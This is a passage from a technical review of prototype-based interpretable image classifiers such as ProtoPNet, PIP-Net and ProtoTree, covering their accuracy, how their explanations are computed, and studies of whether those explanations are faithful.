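If one prototype scores 4, 1 and 3 on three photographs and another scores 4, 2 and 3, their similarity is 1. A third prototype with scores of 1, 4 and 1 would have a similarity of only 1/22 to the first. Merging two prototypes removes one of them, and its class then uses the other. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species merged into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

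Merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet that started with 400. Even merging prototypes at random worked surprisingly well until half were gone, which is further evidence that many were redundant.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species from the beginning. Each bird species has ten slots to fill from a pool of 202 prototypes. At first, every prototype has about a 0.5% chance of filling a given slot. Training gradually shifts the probability onto one prototype for each slot, and a penalty discourages a species from using the same prototype in two slots. Projection then searches the photographs of all the species that share a given prototype.

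The results below are for the same encoder, ResNet-34, on the bird photographs.

| Model | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% |
| ProtoPNet, after pruning | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.7% |

ProtoPool matches ProtoPNet with about an eighth of the prototypes. This makes the full set much easier to inspect, although each species can still have up to ten prototypes.

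### Finding the parts before training the classifier

All these methods learn prototypes mainly from class labels, which can lead a model to group things that look nothing alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with cartoons of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A model that uses one prototype for "happy" can learn to place suns and dogs at the same point in latent space, so it would predict correctly with a prototype that makes no sense to a person.

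PIP-Net therefore begins without labels. Its prototypes are the output channels of the encoder, up to 768 of them in the more accurate version. For every patch, the encoder produces one number per prototype, and these numbers add up to 1, like probabilities. Training shows the encoder two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colors, and asks it to assign matching patches to the same prototype. With $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ as the two lists for the patch in row $h$ and column $w$ of an $H \times W$ grid, the loss is

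$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big).$$

If both versions of a patch give (1, 0, 0), the patch adds nothing to the loss. If both give (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the product is 0.66 and the logarithm adds 0.42. If one gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the patch adds 1.77. The loss is therefore lowest when both versions of each patch are assigned firmly to the same prototype.

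The encoder could satisfy the first loss term by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype. To prevent this, a second term penalizes any prototype that doesn't appear in the current batch of training images. It uses the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so a few clear appearances count as much as hundreds. This lets common things like sky appear often without requiring rare ones to do the same.

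PIP-Net starts learning the classes only after ten passes through the data. It allows no negative weights, and its loss pushes irrelevant weights to zero. PIP-Net displays the training patches that activate a channel most strongly, and it has no projection step because it has no separate prototype vectors.

Nauta and colleagues checked whether a prototype stands for one thing by counting how often its ten best-matching patches showed the same body part. The average was 92% for PIP-Net and 44% for ProtoPNet. Much of this gap comes from the encoder, since PIP-Net averaged 63% with a ResNet encoder.

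Zhu and colleagues rely even more on the encoder. They use DINO and DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on large collections of unlabeled images. For each species, they remove the background patches, sort the rest into three or five groups of similar patches, with the groups about equal in size, and use the average of each group as a prototype. Then they freeze the prototypes and fine-tune a small part added to the encoder, so that each patch moves toward its own prototype and away from the others.

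With the groups but before fine-tuning, the model classified 78% of the birds correctly, and fine-tuning raised this to 91%. Without the constraints on the groups, accuracy was 9%. The distinctiveness score was 94%, compared with 12% for ProtoPNet with the same encoder.

This is a large improvement, but equal-sized groups don't suit birds well, since a beak covers far fewer patches than a wing. The prototypes are also averages, so Bien and Tibshirani's objection to invented positions applies again. To display a prototype, Zhu and colleagues look up the nearest training patch.

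### How many prototypes, and would another run find the same ones?

Elhadri and colleagues list finding the best number of prototypes among the main open problems, because a short list is easier for people to read but a longer one lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes. The results of Nauta and colleagues fit that pattern. ProtoPool, with 202 prototypes, scored 35% on the body-part test, below ProtoPNet's 44% with 2,000. Fitting many visual features into few prototypes may create more mixtures like the sun and the dog.

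Accuracy is little help in choosing the number of prototypes per class. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, ProtoPNet classified 88.5% of birds correctly with three prototypes per class and 88.2% with five.

Newer models start with a maximum number of prototypes, and training removes the unneeded ones. PIP-Net kept 495 of its 768 possible prototypes for the birds and used about four to explain a predicted species. AMP starts with ten per class and adds a small penalty for each one that stays active, much like the λ in Bien and Tibshirani's covering method. Most bird photographs activated three prototypes, and most car photographs activated four. But someone still has to choose the size of the penalty, which affects how many prototypes stay active.

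Two training runs of the same model can also find different prototypes. Training usually starts from random positions and goes through the images in random order, and many sets of prototypes have nearly the same loss. The cluster cost requires only one good match per photograph, so one run could learn prototypes of heads and another prototypes of wings.

Most papers report only how much accuracy varies between runs, and it varies very little. PIP-Net's accuracy on birds varied by 0.2 percentage points over three runs. But two runs can be equally accurate and still give different explanations. This would matter to a hospital that retrains a model after its doctors have checked the prototypes.

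Some prototype models don't have this problem. *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) learned prototypes from wearable pulse and movement sensors. Judging by scatter plots, ten runs from different random starts arranged the prototypes in nearly the same way. Because these prototypes are cluster centers, they have to cover all the data, which probably leaves fewer equally good solutions than ProtoPNet has.

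### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same encoders and the same photographs, cropped to the bird.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
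| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet did better with the two oldest encoders and worse with the other four, by at most 3.5 points. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black-box model at the time, but it also tripled the number of prototypes to read.

Later papers are hard to compare with these results because ProtoPNet's accuracy depends heavily on who trains it. With DenseNet-161 on the same bird dataset, ProtoPNet scored 80.1% for Chen and colleagues, 83.3% for Jia and colleagues, and 76.1% for Lin and Wright. Lin and Wright's own model reached 81.7%, which is 5.6 points above their ProtoPNet but below Jia and colleagues' ProtoPNet. Image size and cropping may explain some of the variation. *ProtoMask* (2025) likewise found that prototype models were less accurate when trained with a common routine instead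 of their original ones.

Comparing models within a single paper is safer than comparing them across papers. Jia and colleagues tested AMP against ordinary networks and against PMG, a black-box model designed to tell similar categories apart.

| Encoder | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | AMP | PMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
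| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

AMP easily beats the ordinary networks and trails PMG by less than a point. On car models, it trails PMG by 1.5 or 1.6 points. PMG is the fairer comparison because AMP, like PMG, has extra components for focusing on small details.

The choice of encoder now matters more than the choice of prototype method. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised the accuracy of a ProtoPNet with five prototypes per class from 78.9% to 88.2%. With DINOv2, their own method reached 90.8%, only 2.6 points more. Their main comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier with the same encoder, so it can't show how much using prototypes lowers accuracy.

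Birds and cars are also a favorable test for prototype models, because all birds have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. Nauta and colleagues tried PIP-Net on PartImageNet, which has 158 much more varied classes. PIP-Net was right 85% of the time with 262 prototypes, while an ordinary network with the same encoder was right 91% of the time. They hadn't tuned PIP-Net for this dataset, so tuning might close some of the six-point gap.

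## How is a single prediction explained by its prototypes?

For each new photograph, a trained ProtoPNet computes the squared distance between each of the 49 encoded patches and each of its 2,000 prototypes. It converts these distances into similarity scores, keeps the highest score for each prototype, and uses learned weights to combine these 2,000 scores into a total for each class.

### From distances to points

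For a squared distance $d^2$, Chen and colleagues define the similarity score as

$$\log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}\right),$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when the patch and the prototype are identical. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives log(1.02 / 0.0201), or about 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.30 gives log(1.30 / 0.3001), or about 1.5. The clay-colored sparrow had nearly the same scores for the head prototypes of its own species and of Brewer's sparrow.

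The formula strongly favors near-perfect matches. Reducing the squared distance from 0.30 to 0.20 adds only 0.3 to the score, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.002 adds 2.2. An identical patch scores 9.2, but it would score 11.5 if ε were ten times smaller. A score of 4 therefore means little by itself, and a user can only compare it with other scores from the same model.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rest of the calculation with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The table shows the points the photograph received for the correct species and for another candidate, the red-cockaded woodpecker.

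| Species | Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | Third example | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-bellied | **Total, all prototypes** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First example | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second example | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
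| Red-cockaded | Third example | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| Red-cockaded | **Total, all prototypes** | | | **16.886** |

Next to each row of numbers, the user sees the prototype, the training photograph it came from, the new photograph with a box around the matching part, and a heat map of the similarity scores. The red-bellied woodpecker's total score is almost 16 points higher than that of the competing class, which makes it more than seven million times as probable after the softmax.

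The three listed prototypes contribute 16.9 points to the winning total, so nearly half comes from prototypes the example leaves out. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) studies how many prototypes a user must see before the prediction is certain. Suppose the three red-bellied scores were the highest of all 2,000. A user who saw only these would know that every other score lies between 0 and 3.890. Ten prototypes of another species could still each score just under 3.890. With weights of 1, that species would get almost 39 points and could be the predicted one instead.

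The method adds prototypes to the list, starting with the highest scores, until no possible values of the scores not listed could change the prediction. A second version also uses the distances between prototypes. If two prototypes are 5 apart and a patch is 1 away from the first, it must be between 4 and 6 away from the second, so the user knows roughly what the second distance is without seeing it. The number of prototypes needed varies from photograph to photograph, so a display with a fixed number may show too few.

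The rival species' total is also surprisingly high. A bird can score highly for a species it doesn't belong to, so the difference between the totals matters more than their size. ProtoPNet can't break this difference down by body part, because one species may have a head prototype when the other has none.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every class a prototype for each of the same six parts and for each of the 15 pairs of parts. Its model, IsoPartFormer, gives a perfect match no penalty and a worse match a penalty in points. If the beak's penalty is 1 point for the predicted species and 2, 3 and 4 points for the next three species, the beak contributes 2 points to the predicted species' lead, because the average penalty for the other three is 3. These contributions add up exactly to the predicted species' lead over the average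 of the other three.

Many later models replace the distance formula with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers and ranges from −1 to 1. According to recent work cited by Soria and colleagues, this change is the main reason for the high accuracy of current prototype networks. The models still multiply each similarity by a weight and sum the results for each class.

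### Turning a prototype into a picture

Projection ties every ProtoPNet prototype to a patch of a known training photograph. To choose which part of the photograph to display, Chen and colleagues run it through the network again and compare all its patches with the prototype. They enlarge the resulting 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, interpolating between the grid points. Then they cut out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose value is at or above the enlarged map's 95th percentile.

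This rule largely determines the size of the rectangle. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, and the top 5% is about 2,500, so the rectangle covers at least the area of a 50 by 50 square, while one grid cell corresponds to only 32 by 32 pixels. If a prototype matches strongly in two distant places, such as both wing tips, the rectangle also includes everything between them. The rectangle doesn't show whether the model used the highlighted region, which is harder to establish.

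PIP-Net shows ten training patches for each prototype, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025). If it showed only one patch, with an orange beak on a white head, the prototype could stand for the beak, the head or the contrast between them. Ten patches with orange beaks on heads of different colors would make it much more likely that the prototype stands for the beak.

### A path through a tree

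*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the long sum with a decision tree model called ProtoTree. Each branching point checks the photograph for one prototype. The photograph goes right if it contains the prototype and left if it doesn't. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the lack of a black stripe near its eye. A missing part can therefore count as evidence, which ProtoPNet's training discourages.

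If $d$ is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch, this time not squared, the probability of going right is $e^{-d}$. A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 90%, and a distance of 1 gives 37%. During training, the photograph goes both ways at every branching point, and the probability of reaching an endpoint is the product of the probabilities along the way. Each endpoint has learned class probabilities, and the model averages them, weighting each endpoint by the probability of reaching it.

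An average over some 200 endpoints is hard to read, so the trained model can instead follow only the most probable path. On the bird photographs, this gave the same answer as the full average 99.9% of the time, and taking the more probable branch at each step did so 98.7% of the time. A path had 8.3 prototypes on average and at most nine.

For a white-breasted nuthatch, the model found a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a white chest, a blue-gray wing and sky in the background. The sky is a shortcut because it isn't part of the bird, and readers can easily spot it in such a short list.

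But each step matters more when the path is short. A bad match in ProtoPNet lowers a species' score by a few points, while one wrong branch in a tree can lead to the wrong species. The steps are also often hard to interpret. On the body-part test that Nauta and colleagues used for PIP-Net, ProtoTree scored only 13%, compared with 44% for ProtoPNet. Prototypes near the top of the tree tend to be the least clear, probably because each has to divide many species into two groups.

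### Abstaining when nothing matches

The softmax function always produces probabilities that add up to 1, so ProtoPNet would assign a bird species even to a photograph of a truck. PIP-Net uses the softmax on its class scores only during training. For a new photograph, it gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1. To score a class, it multiplies each presence score by the prototype's weight for that class, which can't be negative, and adds up the results. If the beagle class has two relevant prototypes with weights of 5 and 4 and presence scores of 0.9 and 1.0, its score is 8.5. If neither prototype is present, the score is zero. When every class scores close to zero, the model abstains. A photograph of a cat and a dog can score highly for both classes.

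Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95% of images of the kind it was trained on. They then counted how many unrelated images it also accepted.

| Trained on | Cats and dogs accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 95% | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | 95% | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | 95% |

These results are good, but the test is easy. A hospital would want a model to abstain when a patient has a lung disease that was missing from the training data, and X-rays of two lung diseases are far more alike than photographs of a cat and a car.

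### Voting among the nearest prototypes

Another option is to let the nearest prototypes vote, as in nearest-neighbor search. The votes can count equally, or closer cases can have more weight, as *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) explains. The explanation then consists of the nearest prototypes and their votes, with no learned class weights to inspect. *This Looks Like It Rather Than That*, by Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues, combines ProtoPNet with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which is useful when new cases may belong to classes the model has never seen.

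A vote can also help identify doubtful cases. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) describes a wildlife survey system that uses animals already labeled by experts as prototypes. The system accepts a species only if more than two-thirds of the nearest prototypes agree, which means at least four out of five. The new animal must also be similar enough to one of the winning prototypes. The minimum is the similarity between the species' most isolated prototype and its nearest neighbor of the same species.

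In one aerial photograph, a Przewalski's horse received four of five votes for its own species, and the system accepted the answer. Another horse in the same scene received only two votes for its species, with the others split between Père David's deer and the onager, a wild ass. The system left this one for an expert.

Potlapally and colleagues compared this system with a version that had to decide every case, using two sets of images from automatic cameras.

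| Dataset | Can it defer? | Wrong automatic decisions | Cases for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENA24 | No | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| ENA24 | Yes | 7.2% | 20.3% |
| LoTE-Animal | No | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| LoTE-Animal | Yes | 10.5% | 19.6% |

The last column includes the cases that experts labeled to create the prototypes. These figures imply that the system would have been wrong on more than half of the cases it deferred, so weak support in the vote was a good sign that a prediction would be wrong. The system was still wrong on 7% to 11% of the cases where the prototypes agreed.

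### What the comparison leaves out

All these displays show which training example the new image resembles, and most also show where and how strongly. They don't show which property makes the two images alike. A match between two pelican heads could be due to the white neck, the beak's color or the beak's shape.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to find out which visual features make a photograph match a prototype. They change the photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measure how much the similarity score drops at the same location. If changing the hue lowers a score from 5 to 2 and warping the shape lowers it only to 4.9, the match depends more on color than on shape. To describe a prototype in general, they average these drops over the training photographs,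 giving more weight to those that resemble the prototype more closely. This is because changing the color of a photograph without a beak can't show whether color matters to a beak prototype.

One example is a prototype showing a green patch from a spotted catbird. The model matched it with a patch of a different color, though a person would probably take the prototype to stand for the color green. The test showed that texture, contrast and shape mattered and hue did not, which makes sense for a spotted bird.

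The method has the usual weaknesses of a post hoc explanation. The changes aren't fully separate, since smoothing out texture can also soften edges, and a warped image of a bird is unlike anything in the training data. Needing such a supplement is also a real limitation for a model that is "interpretable by design". Elhadri and colleagues describe a newer model, LucidPPN, that includes color information in its explanations but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

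Keeping only the best match for each prototype also discards information about how often a part occurs. An X-ray with one lung nodule and an X-ray with ten could get the same score from a nodule prototype. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net may be unsuitable when two classes differ only in how many times a part occurs.

The arrangement of the parts is lost at the same step. ProtoPNet adds up the best scores for the head, wing and tail without checking their relative positions, although each encoded patch may contain some information about its surroundings. Le and colleagues explain that an extension, Deformable ProtoPNet, lets the relative positions of parts adapt to the image. IsoPartFormer's pair scores only partly address the problem. They measure how two parts look together, but the model shifts each part to the center of the grid before encoding it, which appears to remove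 information about the distance between them.

### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

The points for one woodpecker and the path for one nuthatch are local explanations, because each covers a single prediction. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example by listing every prototype and its weights or by printing the entire tree. Nauta and colleagues counted the prototypes in both kinds of explanation for models trained on the bird photographs.

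| Model | Whole model | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 |
| PIP-Net | 495 | 10 |

The figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool are the same in both columns because every similarity score can affect the result. In practice, a user would read only the rows for one or two species. PIP-Net's figure covers all classes and leaves out prototypes with a presence score of 0.1 or less, so it slightly understates what goes into the prediction.

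A global explanation can reveal problems before anyone uses the model. One ProtoTree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. Anyone who inspects the whole tree can find this prototype, but a user who looks only at single predictions will miss it until a photograph reaches that node.

The full list of prototypes doesn't show what each one will match in a new image. A prototype that looks like a lung nodule could still match a rib in a patient's X-ray, and a doctor could notice this only in the explanation of that patient's prediction.

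## Do the explanations show what the model really used?

ProtoPNet calculates its predictions from its similarity scores. In the woodpecker example, the head prototype had a weight of 1.180, so if its similarity score had been 1 lower, the class would have received exactly 1.180 fewer points. SHAP and other post hoc methods usually have to estimate such contributions, but ProtoPNet computes them to make each prediction. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) severely criticizes ProtoPNet's pictures but accepts that a weighted sum faithfully explains a decision. Its only objection to this step is that the similarity score uses a logarithm, so the points aren't proportional to the distances.

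Most people will draw three conclusions from a prototype model's display that the exact arithmetic doesn't support, and each needs its own test. When they see a box around a sparrow's head next to the head of a training sparrow, they will think that the pixels inside the box produced the score, that the model matched the two heads because of a likeness anyone can see, and that the few matches on the screen are enough to identify the species.

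### Did the highlighted region produce the score?

ProtoPNet places its boxes as if each cell of the 7-by-7 grid described only the matching part of the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* by calculating each cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect its numbers. If the first layer of a network combines 3-by-3 neighborhoods, each of its outputs depends on 9 pixels. A second such layer raises this to 25, and modern encoders have dozens of layers. For most of the encoders in earlier part-prototype papers, the average receptive field at the final grid was 100% of the image. The lowest average was about 70%, for VGG-19. ProtoPNet, however, draws its boxes around the top 5% of the heat map.

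This shows that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not by how much. A distant corner of the photograph might change the score only slightly.

Wolf and colleagues proved that the box can also be in entirely the wrong place. Their example is a two-layer network in which each layer copies values from the upper left neighbor. The input is a 3-by-3 image that is blank except for its top left pixel. Each layer shifts the signal down and to the right, so it ends up in the bottom right cell of a 2-by-2 grid. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image, as ProtoPNet does, highlights the bottom right corner, which had no influence. The network is contrived, so the example shows only that a cell's position in the grid doesn't guarantee where in the image its signal came from.

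Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the problem in trained models. For each test photograph of a bird, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew its box. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower that score as much as possible. If the score came from the box alone, nothing would happen. Two of their measures are

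$$\text{activation change} = \frac{g(x)-g(\bar{x})}{g(x)}, \qquad \text{location change} = 1-\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar{x})|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar{x})|},$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $\bar{x}$ the altered one, $g$ the prototype's score and $b$ its box. A score that falls from 4 to 1 gives an activation change of 75%. If the box covers 2,500 pixels before and after, and the two positions share 1,500 of them, the location change is 1 − 1,500/3,500, or 57%.

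Of the four models Sacha and colleagues tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except location change, and TesNet was the least vulnerable. TesNet stayed robust even without its special loss terms, so they suspect that the robustness comes from its similarity function, which projects each patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them.

The test uses the most damaging changes an algorithm can find, which are much more damaging than ordinary backgrounds. It therefore measures how badly the box could mislead a user, not how badly it usually does.

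Each of these teams also proposed a fix. Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, which uses an encoder with small receptive fields and marks exactly the pixels that each cell depends on. They report accuracy competitive with other part-prototype networks. But the guarantee covers only the region as a whole, so a user still can't tell which pixels inside it mattered.

Sacha and colleagues kept the usual encoders and added a loss term. During training, the model processes each image a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and the term penalizes any difference between the two maps of similarity scores. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images. Together, the changes improved the alignment of all four models, ProtoPNet's the most, but the extra pass made training take about 40% longer. Such a penalty discourages the model from using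 pixels outside the highlighted region but doesn't guarantee that it ignores them.

### Drawing a more faithful map

Wolf and colleagues left the trained encoder alone and replaced the picture. Their method, ProtoPFaith, calculates how much each pixel contributes to the distance between the image and a prototype. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and are also the basis of SHAP. For a set $P$ of pixels and a function $f$ that gives the model's output when only some of them are visible, the value of pixel $i$ is

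$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big).$$

A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which pixels could be added. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and the output is 0 with neither, 2 with only A, 1 with only B and 5 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. These values add up to the output of 5, and a pixel that never changes the output gets zero, but ProtoPNet's enlarged maps have neither property.

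A photograph has too many pixels for an exact calculation, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation. To compare the two kinds of map, Wolf and colleagues started with the training image behind each prototype, where the distance is zero, and removed pixels in the order of importance given by each map. If the map is good, the distance should grow quickly as pixels are removed. The table gives the size of the resulting score, where higher is better.

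| Images | ProtoPNet's map | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.0004 | 3.72 |
| Dogs | 0.0018 | 1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.0014 | 8.82 |

The comparison favors ProtoPFaith because Shapley values measure almost exactly what the test measures. Removing scattered pixels may also disturb a network more than removing one compact patch. But a gap of more than a thousandfold is hard to explain by these effects, and it suggests that the pixels in ProtoPNet's boxes contributed very little to the match.

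The new maps are much less pleasant to look at. On birds, they cover most of the head and body and large parts of the background. On the chest X-rays, used to detect pneumonia, ProtoPNet's maps mostly highlight the background. ProtoPFaith's maps cover parts of the lungs, but all the prototypes also include general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

The more faithful maps show that these "parts" are not really parts. Wolf and colleagues describe a trade-off between maps that are easy to understand and maps that are faithful. A better map can expose the problem, but fixing it requires a different model.

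### Keeping the parts of an image separate

These studies from 2023 used convolutional encoders, in which information spreads between neighboring parts of the image. Many newer prototype models use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and share information among all of them through a step called attention. Tomczyk and colleagues tested how much part-prototype models depend on this mixing. They encoded each highlighted region with all other patches removed and measured accuracy on the bird photographs, both with the trained models unchanged and after retraining their last layers under the same restriction.

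| Model | Full attention | Parts encoded alone | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

The middle column overstates the problem, because the models had never been trained on parts without their surroundings. PDiscoFormer regained nearly all of its accuracy after retraining on them. ProtoViT's large drop in accuracy is partly due to its choice of regions, since it reached 44.8% with the regions from Tomczyk and colleagues' own model. But three of the five models remained far below their original accuracy even after retraining.

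Distinct prototypes don't prevent this. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the boxes hardly overlap, but the encodings inside them still contain information from elsewhere.

Using context is not a flaw in itself, and a bird's surroundings or overall shape can be good evidence. The trouble is that the explanation credits this evidence to a beak or a wing. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore also covered parts of the photographs and recorded what happened to the evidence. For each part $n$, let $e_n$ be its evidence in the full photograph, $a_n$ its evidence when only that part is left, and $m_n$ its evidence when only that part is missing. The two measures are

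$$\text{changed}=\frac{\sum_n|a_n-e_n|}{\sum_n|e_n|},\qquad \text{retained}=\frac{\sum_n|m_n|}{\sum_n|e_n|}.$$

Suppose a beak contributes 10 points. If it contributes only 5 when everything else is covered, 50% of its evidence has changed. If it still contributes 8 when the beak itself is covered, 80% of its evidence remains. For ProtoPNet, the measured figures were 49% and 84% when the average color replaced the covered pixels. Across the five models and three ways of covering pixels, 8% to 52% of the evidence changed and 62% to 108% remained.

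How the pixels are covered matters a lot. PDiscoFormer retained 66% of its evidence when they were covered with the average color, but 108% when they were blurred. A blurred wing still has the right colors, so some of the evidence that remains after blurring legitimately comes from the wing.

IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues designed to avoid the leak, encodes each of its six parts without the rest of the image. Information from two parts can mix only in the score for that pair, which the explanation lists separately. Covering the other parts did not change a part's evidence. Covering the part itself with the average color left only 6% of its evidence, compared with 86% in a version of the same model with full attention. This comparison is the best evidence that attention causes the leak, because both versions use the same parts.

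They ran three further tests on the explanations:

- **Removing a part.** They compared each part's claimed contribution with the effect of actually removing it. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the parts in the same order, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.17 for ProtoPNet. (A separate analysis of IsoPartFormer's components gives 0.90.)
- **Swapping a part.** They replaced one part with the same part from an image of another class. On the datasets with closely related classes, the new part pointed to the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The scores of the other parts hardly changed.
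- **Randomizing the model.** They replaced the learned prototypes with random ones. The new explanations had no correlation with the old ones, which rules out the possibility that the explanations depend only on the image.

Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model with full attention. On birds, the isolated model still reached 91.9%, higher than all five models in the table. It has a much larger encoder, but a version with an encoder the size of PDiscoFormer's reached 90.7%.

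IsoPartFormer may still have a smaller leak of information between parts. It finds each part's boundaries using features that another network computes from the image before the parts are separated, and it weights each part by its share of the object's area. The rest of the bird can therefore affect a wing's outline and weight, though not its encoding.

### Do similar encodings look alike?

Even if a score comes entirely from the highlighted region, the model may have matched that region to a prototype for a reason that nobody can see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether patches that look similar to people also get high similarity scores.

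Their first experiment tried to make ProtoPNet find a bird's head on its stomach. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that had matched a sensible place. Then they added noise that changed each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. An algorithm adjusted the noise over 40 steps to increase

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c\in T}s_c-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}s_c ,$$

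where $s_c$ is the prototype's similarity score in grid cell $c$, $S$ contains the cells where it originally matched, and $T$ contains the cells on the stomach. In their example, the head prototype ended up matching the stomach even more strongly than it had matched the head. The model still predicted the right species, so a user who checked only the prediction would not have noticed anything wrong.

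Carefully crafted noise can fool almost any neural network, and Hoffmann and colleagues call their result "not overly surprising". They give examples but don't report how often the attack succeeds. The examples prove that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible likeness, but a hospital is unlikely to encounter such noise by accident.

The second experiment is more realistic. Before training, the researchers saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. They left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. After training, they gave the model compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs from the compressed species. The best-matching prototypes had high scores for the compressed versions but much lower scores for the uncompressed versions, and accuracy fell too.

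The model had learned compression as a shortcut, but its explanations showed one bird's head next to another. The similarity score was faithful in the sense that it fell when the evidence the model was using disappeared. But the pictures misled the user about what that evidence was. Something similar could happen if one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease and its scanner left a slight pattern on them.

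Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. Isolating the parts, as IsoPartFormer does, wouldn't help here, because compression leaves artifacts inside every part. Limited receptive fields and alignment losses don't address the problem either, because they only make sure that the score comes from the right place, not the right feature.

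Elhadri and colleagues still list this gap between the model's measure of similarity and people's judgments as an open problem for part-prototype models. User studies can test whether people agree with ordinary matches, without any added noise.

### Are the prototypes on the screen enough?

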